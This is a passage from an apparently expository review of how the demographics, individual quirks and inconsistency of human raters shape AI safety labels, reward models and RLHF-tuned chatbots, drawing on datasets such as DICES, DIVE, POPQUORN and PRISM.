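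A broad group's index can also mask differences within the group. The index for White raters as a whole was 0.91, not significantly different from 1, but White women's was 0.75, far below White men's.

Rastogi and colleagues calculated the same index for DIVE. It was highest for Black raters from Generation Z (1.38) and Black Millennials (1.29). The paper's main table gives 1.39 and 1.30, but the more precise figures in its appendix round to the lower values. Generation Z as a whole had an index of only 1.03 or 1.04 (the text and table differ). In the paper's tables, Black raters' agreement with each other is 0.26 and their agreement with others is 0.23. One sentence in the paper describes these two parts of the index the wrong way round.

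The two datasets can be compared for several combinations of gender and ethnicity:

| Raters | Index in DICES (350 conversations) | Index in DIVE (images) |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 1.26 | 1.02 |
| White women | 0.75 | 1.14 |
| Black women | 1.13 | 1.12 |
| Latina women | 1.20 | 1.03 |
| Asian women | 0.54 | 1.05 (East Asian), 1.15 (South Asian) |

Only Black women have a similar index in both datasets. Some of the DICES values may be flukes, since that dataset had just nine White men and nine Asian women, and of these five DICES values only the one for White men remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of groups tested. The tasks and ethnic categories also differ. Still, the table gives little reason to think a team could learn once which groups have distinctive views on safety and then recruit accordingly. Prabhakaran and colleagues found a different pattern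 among about 4,300 people in 21 countries who rated how offensive social media posts were. Region and age mattered, and people over 50 in China and culturally related countries had the highest index (2.23).

### What five raters would have decided

Rastogi and colleagues simulated how many verdicts would change if a company hired different raters, which an index does not measure. For a given group, such as South Asian raters, they drew five responses to each image from members and five from everyone else. They averaged each set and called the image unsafe if the average exceeded a threshold. They repeated this 100 times and counted the images that the group flagged and the others did not in at least half of the repetitions.

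Of the 450 images in the "bias" category, South Asian, Latino and Black raters each flagged between 24 and 28 (about 5 or 6%) that other raters passed. White raters passed 17 that non-White raters flagged. South Asian raters also flagged several violent and explicit images that others passed. Women flagged between 9 and 14 more images than men in each category, including most of the images that men flagged. Age made little difference for violent and explicit images, but Generation Z raters flagged more images in the bias category than older raters did.

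These counts are conservative because the simulation includes only images whose label reliably depends on who rates them. It leaves out a probably larger number for which the choice of raters only changes the probability of a flag. For example, if a panel of five group members would flag an image 60% of the time and a panel of five outsiders 40% of the time, the group flags it while the outsiders pass it in only 36% of repetitions (0.6 × 0.6). The image isn't counted, although the choice of raters clearly affects its label.

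### Does a 3 mean the same from everyone?

Averaging scores assumes that people use the scale in the same way. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, tested this assumption on DIVE. They needed some standard of which images were really unsafe, and tried two: the policy raters' verdicts, and the scores of all the other members of the public. Write $U=1$ if the standard counts an image as unsafe, $U=0$ if it does not, and $S$ for the score that a group gives it. If the group's scores follow severity, then

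$$P(U=1 \mid S=s_1) \ge P(U=1 \mid S=s_2) \quad \text{whenever } s_1 > s_2,$$

$$P(S \ge s \mid U=1) \ge P(S \ge s \mid U=0) \quad \text{for every score } s.$$

Under the first condition, an image with a higher score must be at least as likely to be unsafe as one with a lower score. Under the second, unsafe images must receive high scores at least as often as safe ones. A group can do well on the second and badly on the first. For example, suppose 10% of the images a group scores 0 are unsafe, as are 50% of the images at each of the scores 1, 2 and 3. The group separates safe from unsafe images fairly well, but an image it scores 3 is no more likely to be unsafe than one it scores 1.

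When the policy raters were the standard, Latino and East Asian subgroups came closest to this pattern, doing worst on the first condition and about as well as anyone else on the second. When the rest of the public was the standard, Black subgroups did worst on both. For any Black subgroup, 24 of the 29 subgroups that make up the rest of the public are not Black, so the result means that Black raters disagreed with a mostly non-Black majority about which images were severe, not that they used the scale carelessly. They didn't come last when the policy raters were the standard, and Mishra and colleagues suggest that the written rules may cover harms to marginalised groups better than a popular vote does.

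A company that dropped "unresponsive" raters for quality control would lose Black raters first under one standard, and Latino and East Asian raters first under the other. Mishra and colleagues warn against using their measures to exclude groups and recommend choosing the most responsive raters within every group. This maintains each group's numbers but still favours members whose views are closest to the chosen standard.

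### Experts and the public

Trust and safety specialists, who write the rater guidelines and oversee evaluations, also labelled the 350 conversations in DICES. One specialist labelled each conversation and five others checked the label. Aroyo and colleagues found that the specialists' label differed from the public's majority vote on 34% of conversations. The specialists said "unsafe" and the public said "safe" on 30% of conversations, and the reverse was true on 4%.

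DIVE seems to show the opposite. Rastogi and colleagues compared the public's scores with the policy raters' judgements and the outputs of two automated safety filters, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma. All three missed many images that the public scored as biased. They all did better on explicit images, but only the policy raters and LlavaGuard also did better on violent ones.

Much of this reversal probably comes from how the researchers chose the DIVE images. When they ran short of images on which opinion was split, they gave images that every policy rater had passed priority over images that every policy rater had flagged. As a result, the five policy raters had unanimously passed 366 of the 1,000 images and unanimously flagged only 55, whereas they had unanimously flagged 44% of the original collection. The paper's counts imply that a majority of policy raters called about 53% of that collection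 unsafe, compared with 24% of DIVE. Because the selection removed most of the images they had flagged, policy raters were bound to look lenient on the rest.

DICES and DIVE also combine the public's answers in ways that push the results in opposite directions. DICES uses a majority vote, which tends to produce "safe" when only about a third of individual votes are "unsafe". DIVE takes the higher of each person's two harm scores and then the most common result for each image, which makes the public look stricter.

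Selection is a less convincing explanation for why the misses were concentrated in bias. The two automated filters weren't used to choose the images, yet they and the policy raters unanimously passed 307 of the 450 biased images (68%), compared with 38% of the explicit images and 35% of the violent ones. A severed limb is easy to recognise from a written rule, but recognising that a picture of "Mexican men" repeats a stereotype takes knowledge that the rule may not contain. Rastogi and colleagues have no demographic data on the policy raters, so they can't tell whether the gap comes from the rules or from the people applying them.

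Experts also disagree with one another. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated chatbots' answers about mental health. One gave a higher score than another in 52% of comparisons and a lower score in 15%. When rating how well the chatbots respected boundaries, the stricter of these two gave 332 of 360 answers a 2, while the more generous one gave a mix of 3s, 4s and 5s. If either had been the only expert, the chatbots' measured quality would have been quite different.

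Training experts together doesn't necessarily remove such differences. For *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of how chatbots handle teenagers' mental health, three clinicians practised together on 30 conversations over two rounds. Their agreement was still only 0.55 on the usual scale, partly because they differed over when a given safety criterion applied at all. The researchers attributed the disagreement to the clinicians' different specialties, workplaces and training. The figure is well above DIVE's 0.24, but these conversations, unlike DIVE's, weren't selected for being divisive.

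### Contested items and ordinary ones

Both DICES and DIVE consist of material from people trying to make a system misbehave, and DIVE's designers then favoured disputed cases. The gaps between groups may be much smaller in ordinary use. Suppose that one conversation in a hundred divides two groups by 34 points, as the lynching-tree conversation did, and that they agree completely about the other 99. Their overall rates of "unsafe" would then differ by about a third of a percentage point. That difference would hardly matter to a developer who wanted to know how often a chatbot upsets its users, but the disputed cases would still matter to one choosing a safety filter's threshold, because setting the threshold means deciding those cases.

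Experts rated more than 40% of the 350 conversations in DICES as benign, mostly banter. The estimates for Indigenous and White raters suggest that the gap between these two groups grows with the severity of the conversation. But even the benign conversations came from people trying to provoke the chatbot.

DIVE included five plainly harmless images for each rater, such as a photograph of an Irish dog, as attention checks. The researchers expected everyone to score these images as not at all harmful, and raters who did not risked removal from the main analysis. The images therefore cannot show whether groups differ on everyday material.

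## Is the disagreement explained by demographic groups, by individuals or by noise?

Two raters may disagree about whether a chatbot's answer is unsafe because they belong to groups with different experiences, because they differ as individuals, or because one of them clicked without much thought. Researchers can test these explanations by checking what predicts a person's ratings. If group differences are responsible, a rater's age, gender and ethnicity should help to predict their ratings. If individual differences are responsible, those traits should help little, but a person's earlier ratings should predict their later ones. If the ratings are mostly noise, even earlier ratings won't help much, and people will often score the same item differently the second time.

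A dataset can contain all of these at once. In simplified form, the score that rater $i$ gives item $j$ on occasion $t$ is

$$\text{score}_{ijt} = \text{item}_j + \text{group}_{g(i)} + \text{person}_i + \text{remainder}_{ijt},$$

where the person term is how much stricter or more lenient someone is than the rest of their group. In most datasets each rater sees each item once. A sincere but unusual view of one item and a moment's inattention then both end up in the remainder, and nothing in the data separates them.

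### How one strict rater can look like a group

In a hypothetical study, two groups of ten raters, A and B, judge the same 100 answers. Nineteen of the twenty raters each call 20% of the answers unsafe. The twentieth, a member of B, calls 90% unsafe. Group B's overall rate is 27%, against 20% for A.

Nine of B's ten members are exactly as strict as everyone in A, so the seven-point gap comes from one person. Counting people instead of ratings gives a standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation) of 7 points, as large as the gap itself. An analyst who treats the 2,000 ratings as separate pieces of evidence will calculate a standard error of only 1.9 points, conclude that a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times, and report that B is stricter. Collecting more ratings from the same people makes the mistake worse. With 1,000 answers from each person,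 the analyst's standard error would fall to 0.6 points, while the correct one would stay near 7.

The usual protection is a random intercept, the separate baseline for each rater that the DICES analysis used. The model estimates how widely baselines vary from person to person, and attributes the strict rater's extra "unsafe" votes to that person. It treats a group difference as convincing only if the difference is larger than one would expect between two random sets of ten people. Roughly, the naive standard error is too small by a factor of

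$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho},$$

where $m$ is the number of ratings per person and $\rho$ is the share of the variation, after allowing for the items, that comes from lasting differences between raters.

### What is left of the group effects

*Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) modelled the ratings in four datasets of harmful language. The models included a baseline for every rater and every item, the raters' traits, and about a hundred or more features of the wording, such as the number of slurs. They also included interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on another. Testing so many effects would produce flukes, so the researchers used a method that pulls small or uncertain effects towards zero, and reported only the effects that remained.

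In POPQUORN, 262 people rated 1,500 Reddit comments for offensiveness on a five-point scale. Seven effects remained in the analysis. Five were features of the wording, such as hateful or negative words, and two were interactions between wording and rater traits. No rater trait remained on its own. In the interactions, hateful words raised the scores of older raters more than those of younger ones, and men and women responded differently to comments that named people.

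Jiaxin Pei and David Jurgens, who created the dataset, reported in 2023 that several traits did affect these ratings. Their model had a baseline for each comment but not for each rater. Maurer and colleagues reran the model with and without baselines for raters, leaving out the method that shrinks small effects. Of the 16 trait estimates, 14 were statistically significant when the model had baselines only for comments, but none were after the researchers added baselines for raters.

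The estimates hardly changed. Black raters scored comments 0.18 points higher than the comparison group in the first model and 0.19 points higher in the second, but the standard error grew from 0.04 to 0.16. The second model is therefore compatible with Black raters scoring comments anywhere from about 0.1 points lower to 0.5 points higher. This rerun removes the evidence for group differences in POPQUORN, but it doesn't show that the differences are zero, and 262 people are too few to determine whether they are. The other standard errors also grew about 3.6-fold. Given that increase and about 50 ratings per person, the formula above implies that lasting differences between raters make up roughly a quarter of the variation that the comments don't explain.

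The results for MHS, a collection of social media comments rated for hate speech, were similar. No rater trait survived on its own, and 11 of the 15 surviving effects were features of the wording. Age mattered in combination with politics, with older raters giving lower scores than younger ones among conservatives and higher scores among liberals. Opposite patterns like these can cancel out, as they did for gender in DICES.

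In D3CODE, about 4,300 people from several countries rated online comments for toxicity. The researchers split the raters randomly into halves and analysed each half separately. The only rater characteristic that had an effect by itself in both halves was a moral attitude, the importance people attach to protecting the vulnerable from harm. Interactions between wording and rater characteristics made up about 40% of the effects found in the two halves. For example, women may give higher toxicity scores to comments that contain slurs about prostitution. Only about half of the effects appeared in both halves, even though the halves had similar demographics and rated the same comments under the same instructions.

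The fourth dataset, CTDP, was too large to analyse whole, so Maurer and colleagues analysed three random subsets. Two rater characteristics were retained in all three: whether the rater was fine with seeing the comment, and whether they thought a platform should remove it. These are close to restatements of the toxicity rating, so they explain little about why people differ.

The interactions need more caution than the findings about single traits. A random intercept accounts for people who are stricter about everything, but not for people who react unusually strongly to one kind of content. If two or three older raters in a sample particularly dislike slurs, their ratings can still show up as an age effect. Preventing this requires a separate slope for each rater's response to slurs, which Maurer and colleagues left out because it was computationally infeasible. They also found that one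 interaction came from the way comments were assigned. Hindu raters in MHS happened to receive many of the comments with slang, misspellings and non-Latin characters, and tended to rate them as not hateful.

Some group differences remain when a model gives each rater their own baseline tendency to apply a label. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2025) analysed judgements of whether English and Spanish tweets were sexist. In a model that treated every label as independent, women were significantly more likely than men to call a tweet sexist. That difference was no longer significant when the model included baselines for raters and tweets. But Latino raters still had about half the odds of White raters of calling a tweet sexist, and raters in Africa had about a sixteenth of the odds of those in Europe.

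The paper estimates that tweets account for about 79% of the variation, lasting differences between raters for 13% and language for under 1%. The remaining 8% is random error, which is built into any model of this type by assumption, whatever the raters' demographics. The paper's headline figure misreads this 8% as the share explained by demographic traits.

### Predicting the ratings of someone new

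Researchers can also compare groups with individuals by testing how well each predicts ratings. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) combined five datasets containing 147,297 ratings from 2,614 Americans, who had judged texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. The safety ratings came from the smaller DICES set. The researchers trained a language model to predict each rating from one of four inputs: the text alone; the text with the rater's age, gender, race and education; the text with an identifying number for the rater; or all of these together.

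When the model predicted how raters in its training data would rate new texts, adding the four traits improved its predictions slightly. Adding each rater's identifying number improved them much more, and adding the traits as well made no substantial difference. The number also helped the model reproduce how opinion was split on contested texts. Neither input helped with raters who were not in the training data. The number could not have helped, because it carries no information about a new rater, but the traits should have helped if the model had learned how, say, older women tend to rate.

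A further comparison suggests that the model had instead learned to recognise individual raters from their traits. The small gain from traits came mainly from raters whose combination of traits was unique in the test set, such as a Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree. There was little or no gain for raters with common profiles.

This result is compatible with the modest group differences in DICES and DIVE, because a real difference between averages can be useless for predicting individuals. If one group calls an answer unsafe 33% of the time and another 45% of the time, the best guess for any member of either group is still "safe", so knowing someone's group doesn't change the prediction. The model also had little data for learning how traits relate to judgements, because that requires comparing raters, and the 36,050 safety ratings came from only 104 people.

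Several papers from 2026 report that traits do help. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, argue that earlier work used too few traits at a time. They combined eight, including education and political ideology, to predict individual judgements of hate speech and toxicity. On hate speech, their best model reached an F1 score of 0.73, against 0.42 for a model that saw only the text. (F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of hateful items caught, and 1 is perfect.)

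Most of that gain reflects an unusually weak text-only model. When Zhang and Çöltekin used two other standard methods of representing the text, the text-only score rose to about 0.70 and the gain from traits shrank to about 0.01. On toxicity, the gain with those methods was 0.03 to 0.04, which is more persuasive. But the text-only model learned from majority votes while the others learned from individual labels, so the gains may not come entirely from traits. The test also used new texts but not new raters, since all but one of the 2,316 raters in the hate-speech data appeared in training. A combination of eight traits also comes even closer to identifying a single rater than a combination of four.

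Other new models provide similar evidence but don't settle the question. Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026), in *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, improved predictions of how groups judge toxicity, using only each rater's group membership. Predicting a group's judgement is easier than predicting one member's, because individual differences partly average out. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2026) reports that a model with demographic information does especially well on datasets with a lot of disagreement. Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, start from the observation that such information improves predictions in some settings and acts as noise in others. They examine whether this depends on the type of model and on properties of the data, including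 the amount of disagreement.

*Learning Who Disagrees* (Shetty, Weerasooriya and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant of these to AI safety because it uses DICES. Its model, DiADEM, learns how much weight to give each of a rater's traits. The model's predictions of how much raters would disagree had a correlation of 0.75 with their actual disagreement, and race and age received the most weight. Shetty and colleagues conclude that modelling who the raters are is essential. But a model can predict which conversations will be contested largely from the conversations themselves, so the correlation doesn't show how much the traits contribute. The large weights on race and age don't show this either if a rater's profile can identify them, because the model could then be learning how individuals rate rather than how groups do. The test Orlikowski and colleagues used, with raters who weren't in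 the training data, would separate the two.

### Ratings that express no stable view

Both explanations so far depend on raters having a view to report. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on a long tradition of survey research to argue that raters often don't have one. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, often gave what looked like random answers. Many apparently had no opinion and answered to be cooperative, a response that survey researchers call a non-attitude. Other people do have relevant values but construct a judgement on the spot, which depends on the wording or whatever comes to mind first.

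Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes from weak preferences. If someone prefers answer A to answer B 75% of the time, training a model on their choices is defensible, because the choices still show which answer they tend to like. Responses that reflect a non-attitude contain no such information, and collecting more of them doesn't help.

Their first evidence comes from PRISM, where people scored chatbot answers to their own questions on a 100-point scale. Of 683 pairs of near-identical questions, the researchers found 136 in which one person's scores were at least 15 points apart. The chatbot had given the same answer both times in only 65 of the 136, and scoring different answers differently isn't inconsistent. The researchers then examined the 44 pairs in which the question, the answer and the chatbot were all the same. One person had given scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same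 stock reply to "Hello".

Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as judgements constructed on the spot. All the non-attitudes involved greetings, thanks or plain factual questions. Only four cases concerned contested values, although Ghafouri and colleagues say the problem is common for those judgements. They selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent, so the cases can't show how often people contradict themselves.

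The second dataset, PluriHarms, is closer to safety work. A hundred people scored the harmfulness of requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100. Three pairs of requests had the same meaning, in the researchers' view, but different wording. In 71% of cases a rater's two scores were within 15 points, and in 17% they were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. But raters on average scored the reworded version 15 points lower, so many of them evidently saw a difference that the researchers did not. In four other pairs, one request was meant to be clearly more harmful, but 8% of the responses scored it more than 15 points lower than the other.

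This kind of noise exists, but in PluriHarms it seems to affect only a minority of the ratings. Inattention probably explains some of it. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that raters who passed attention checks were also inconsistent, and that the inconsistency varied with the wording and type of content, which carelessness alone would not produce. Consistency checks also miss differences in how raters interpret the question. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and one who always takes it to mean "comforting" will both look perfectly reliable, although they are answering different questions.

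### What changes when inconsistent raters are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues tried dropping the least consistent raters from PluriHarms as quality control. They report that this reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests in simulations with five raters per request. The more consistent half of the raters also gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. The paper's summary describes this gap as the shift that filtering causes, but dropping the less consistent half would raise the average of the whole pool by about half as much, or 6.6 points, which is still a large change for quality control to make.

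Whether the filtered scores are better depends on what the filter measures. PluriHarms has almost no repeated items, so the researchers could not check whether people gave the same answer twice. Instead, they sorted the requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and compared how much each person's scores varied within a theme with how much they varied in random sets of that person's scores. They counted relatively low variation within themes as consistency.

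Two requests might both concern child abuse, one from a parent who wants to prevent it and one from somebody planning it. A careful rater might score them 5 and 100 and be counted as inconsistent, while a rater who reacts only to the topic might score both 95 and be counted as consistent. The filter would favour the second rater, whose average is also higher. This could explain at least part of the link between consistency and strictness, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as a sign that unstable raters are too permissive. They leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model (a model trained on human ratings to score another model's answers).

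In the same data, none of the traits examined, including age, ethnicity, education and politics, predicted which raters were inconsistent. Filtering out inconsistent raters may therefore make a pool's judgements harsher without changing its demographics, and a developer who checked only the demographics would miss the shift.

Filters based on agreement with other raters can remove sincere people with minority opinions, as entry tests can. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested three common filters of this kind on fairly subjective tasks. They are based on the assumption that careless raters answer more randomly than honest ones, but on these tasks careless raters often answered less randomly.

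Suppose the majority calls 80 of 100 answers safe and 20 unsafe. A rater who clicks "safe" every time without reading agrees with the majority on 80. A sincere but stricter rater who flags the same 20 answers plus 25 others agrees on 75. A rule that requires 80% agreement keeps the first rater and removes the second.

*NUTMEG* (2025) introduces a method that estimates a separate correct label for each group of raters, so that a minority's shared view doesn't count as error. In simulations, it recovered the right labels for both majority and minority groups, where standard methods could make good raters look like poor ones. However, the method needs enough minority raters on each item to tell a shared view from a mistake, and many projects have only one or two. It also can't distinguish careless raters from those whose views are unusual within their own group, and such people seem to account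 for much of the disagreement.

### More people, with fewer ratings from each

If group averages differ modestly and individuals differ widely, one or two members are a poor guide to a group's views. For example, members of one group might call 40% of answers unsafe on average and members of another 48%, with individuals in both typically falling within 20 points of their group's average. If a team hired one person from each group, the person from the stricter group would be the stricter of the two only about 61% of the time. With 25 people from each, the group averages would be in the right order about 92% of the time. The verdicts of a pool with one member from each of five ethnic groups will therefore depend mostly on which five individuals were hired, even though the pool looks diverse.

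A fixed number of ratings therefore gives a more accurate average when the ratings come from more people. If a quarter of the unexplained variation comes from lasting differences between raters, as in the POPQUORN estimate, the average of 1,000 ratings from 100 people has about half the error of the average of 1,000 ratings from 20 people. Large labelling projects often use a few raters who each label many items, because training fewer people is cheaper.

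However, short workloads make it harder to tell an unusual rater from a careless one. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and its repeat. They estimate that judging an individual's consistency takes 15 to 20 repeats, so at that rate each rater needs a workload of about 200 items or more. A team that gives each rater fewer items can still use repeats to estimate how noisy the whole pool is, but it has weaker grounds for removing any particular rater.

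Demographic quotas are still useful in such a pool because they guard against leaving out a group altogether, and because some group differences, such as those between regions in the sexism data, remain under the stricter analysis. Quotas probably matter most for content about a particular group. Maurer and colleagues suggest having many women of different backgrounds rate items with slurs aimed at women, while fewer raters are enough for items that nobody disputes.

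## Does the choice of raters change the trained model and its ranking?

Developers use ratings to train chatbots and to rank them. In training, raters' choices go through several steps before they affect what a chatbot writes, and those steps can increase or reduce a skew in the rater pool. A ranking depends more directly on the ratings, but it can also change with the topics people discuss and with chance.

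### From ratings to behaviour

In the usual form of RLHF, a reward model learns from raters' choices between two answers to the same prompt. It gives answer $a$ to prompt $x$ a score $r(x,a)$. The gap between two scores predicts how often raters would pick one answer over the other:

$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,a)-r(x,b))}}$$

Developers then tune the chatbot towards high-scoring answers without letting it drift too far from the model they started with. In the ideal case, as Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, explain, the tuned model gives each answer with probability

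$$\pi_{\text{tuned}}(a \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(a \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,a)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the original model's probability and $\beta$ is how hard the developers push for a high score.

A modest skew among raters can make a chatbot give one kind of answer almost every time. Suppose that group A prefers a blunt answer to a gentle one 70% of the time, and group B does so 30% of the time. In a pool that is half A and half B, the two answers are equally popular and get the same score. In a pool that is two-thirds A, raters pick the blunt answer 57% of the time, so its score is 0.27 higher than the gentle answer's. If the original chatbot gave both answers equally often, the tuned one would give the blunt answer 57% of the time with $\beta = 1$, 79% with $\beta = 5$ and 94% with $\beta = 10$.

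The same skew has little effect on the chatbot's behaviour when the groups agree on which answer is better. If A prefers the blunt answer 90% of the time and B 70%, the two pools prefer it 83% and 80% of the time. With $\beta = 5$, the chatbot gives it at least 99.9% of the time in both cases, so a user would not notice the difference. The skew does change the probability the reward model predicts, and so its calibration.

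Averaging over many raters reduces the effect of individual quirks, but not of a preference that most of the pool shares.

Later training can also weaken a rater skew. In Constitutional AI, developers write down principles and a model judges answers against them. A rule against insulting users would limit bluntness regardless of who the raters were, but it would also give more influence to the rule's writer. How much of the skew survives this step is unknown. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the most direct experiment on rater groups, left Constitutional AI for future work.

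### Tuning models on one group's ratings

Ali and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness on five-point scales, which produced 27,375 ratings. The prompts all concerned gender, and many came from collections designed to provoke bad answers. An open model without safety filtering wrote the 1,761 answers and was sometimes given instructions, such as to reply as a believer in patriarchy. The items are unusually contentious, like those in DICES and DIVE.

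Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher rating for toxicity, which the paper reports as men rating answers "18% less toxic". If 40% of women agreed that an answer was toxic, about 35% of men would. Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, and conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals. (The paper's summary gives 27.9% for conservatives, which is the figure for sensitivity.) People aged 51 to 60 had 41% lower odds than those under 31 of giving a higher rating for helpfulness.

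The statistical model gave each participant their own baseline, so a few strict people can't easily explain these differences. Of the 70 effects it tested, seven were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce three or four. Four of the seven, including the two for Black participants, are unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence for the gender difference in toxicity is a little weaker.

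The researchers then tuned separate copies of seven small open models (1 to 14 billion parameters) on ratings from women or men, liberals or conservatives, and White or Black participants, with equal numbers of ratings in each comparison. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred answers without training a separate reward model. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored the tuned models' answers. Two human experts checked 50 of its scores, with 85% agreement.

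The choice of raters had a measurable effect. The table compares it with the effects of technical choices in the same paper, where scores appear to run from 0 to 1.

| Comparison | Difference in the tuned models |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | Toxicity 0.035 lower |
| Liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' | Emotional awareness 0.049 higher |
| White participants' ratings instead of Black participants' | Emotional awareness 0.046 higher |
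| Five-point scale instead of a binary one | Toxicity 0.044 lower |
| All ratings kept instead of a majority vote | Toxicity 0.084 lower |
| DPO instead of another tuning method, GRPO | Toxicity 0.139 lower |

This is experimental evidence that changing the raters changes a model, but it has limits. All seven models were trained on ratings from the same participants, so their consistency doesn't show that a new sample of women and men would produce the same gap. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' emotional awareness, and its scores may fit some groups' idea of emotional awareness better than others'. Commercial chatbots also go through much more training than these models did, some of which could weaken or strengthen the effect.

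### Raters compared with technical choices

The raters' gender affected toxicity less than any of the technical choices in the table, though the effect of the choice of scale was similar in size. A normal change in recruitment would have a smaller effect, because the comparison is between an all-female pool and an all-male one. If the effect is proportional to the share of women, moving from 50% to 60% women would lower toxicity by only about 0.0035.

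The choice of raters mattered more for emotional awareness. Tuning on everyone's ratings raised that score by 0.083, and models tuned on liberals' and conservatives' ratings differed by 0.049, more than half that improvement. This difference is also close to the 0.055 gap between DPO and GRPO.

Ali and colleagues report that keeping all the ratings, including those that conflict, reduced toxicity about 53% more than a majority vote did (0.242 against 0.158, compared with untuned models). They conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives. However, averaging the ratings reduced toxicity by 0.229, almost as much as keeping them all, while using a single rater's score for each answer reduced it by 0.146. Averaging and single-rater scoring both supply one score per answer, so much of the gain from averaging probably comes from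 combining several noisy ratings and from keeping shades of opinion between "agree" and "disagree". This helps even if minority views are lost in the average.

Training only on answers that all raters scored identically reduced toxicity by just 0.039. This method discarded the roughly 85% of answers on which raters disagreed.

The five-point scale reduced toxicity about 22% more than the binary one (0.242 against 0.198). However, the researchers created the binary scale by merging the five-point ratings and dropping the neutral ones, so it also had less data. Asking participants for a yes or no from the start might give a different result.

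### Whose choices do reward models predict?

Another approach is to check whose choices finished reward models predict best. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, did this with nine open reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, using the ratings in PRISM. They paired up the answers that each participant had scored for the same prompt. A group's agreement rate is the share of its members' pairs that the reward model puts in the same order as the participant did. For each of nine traits, they measured the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest agreement rates.

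| Trait | Gap, in percentage points, across the nine reward models | People in the smallest group |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.8 to 5.6 | 20 |
| Age | 1.0 to 5.4 | 95 |
| Employment | 1.3 to 5.3 | 43 |
| Marital status | 2.0 to 7.3 | 21 |
| Education | 2.5 to 6.0 | 3 |
| Location | 2.7 to 8.1 | 43 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 to 8.4 | 8 |
| English proficiency | 4.2 to 11.1 | 5 |
| Religion | 7.8 to 16.1 | 3 |

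The biggest gaps involve some of the smallest groups. The ten religious groups include Sikhs, with three people, Hindus, with five, and followers of folk religions, with six. The three Sikhs supplied about 140 pairs. Even if those pairs were independent, chance would typically shift their agreement rate by about four points, and pairs from only three people are far from independent. Measuring the gap between the highest and lowest of ten groups selects for these chance shifts. The gaps for location are more believable because every region had at least 43 people.

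Li and colleagues report very small p-values for many of the gaps, but they make the same mistake as the analyst in the strict-rater example. They treat every pair as independent, even though four scores from one person produce six pairs.

Even a real gap between groups in how closely a reward model's scores match their ratings can arise without the model underweighting any group's values. PRISM participants chose their own topics, and the match will be weaker for a group that asks harder or more divisive questions. It will also be weaker for people who score erratically.

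The audit also tested how reward models score opinions associated with different groups. The researchers asked GPT-4o to answer controversial questions, such as whether to legalise internet gambling, as if it belonged to each group. On average, the answers it wrote as a non-religious person scored higher than those it wrote as a Muslim or a Buddhist, and the answers it wrote as a White person scored higher than those it wrote as an Indigenous person. Because GPT-4o wrote all the answers, the reward models were scoring its impression of each group, which may be a stereotype.

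### Can the gaps be traced to the raters?

Li and colleagues suggest that the gaps reflect who labelled the training data. They point out that much of the labelling takes place in English-speaking regions with low labour costs, and that chatbots are used more in richer countries. This is an inference. They acknowledge that developers rarely document who gave the feedback, so nobody can compare the gaps with the make-up of the rater pools. At least four of the nine reward models also learned partly from UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by GPT-4 rather than human raters.

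The language model that a reward model is built on is another possible cause. Christian and colleagues studied ten leading open reward models, each built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They gave each reward model a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded its score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. A reward model built on Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while one built on Llama scored "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

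The pattern also held across 54 versions of the question. Llama-based reward models favoured words about individual achievement, and Gemma-based ones favoured words about relationships. The same difference was present in the original language models before any preference training. Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models on identical data and found the inherited difference surprisingly durable. A developer who saw a reward model favour individualism could easily blame the raters for a preference the original language model already had.

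The training data still matter. Two reward models in the audit, RM-Mistral-7B and Eurus-RM-7B, started from the same language model but learned from different datasets, and their gaps for religion were 14.9 and 9.9 points. But the datasets differ in their prompts and answers as well as their raters. Isolating the effect of the raters would require keeping the starting model and the items the same and changing only the raters, as the tuning experiment did. Li and colleagues also leave open whether a fairer reward model would make the final chatbot fairer.

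### PRISM and the people who choose the model

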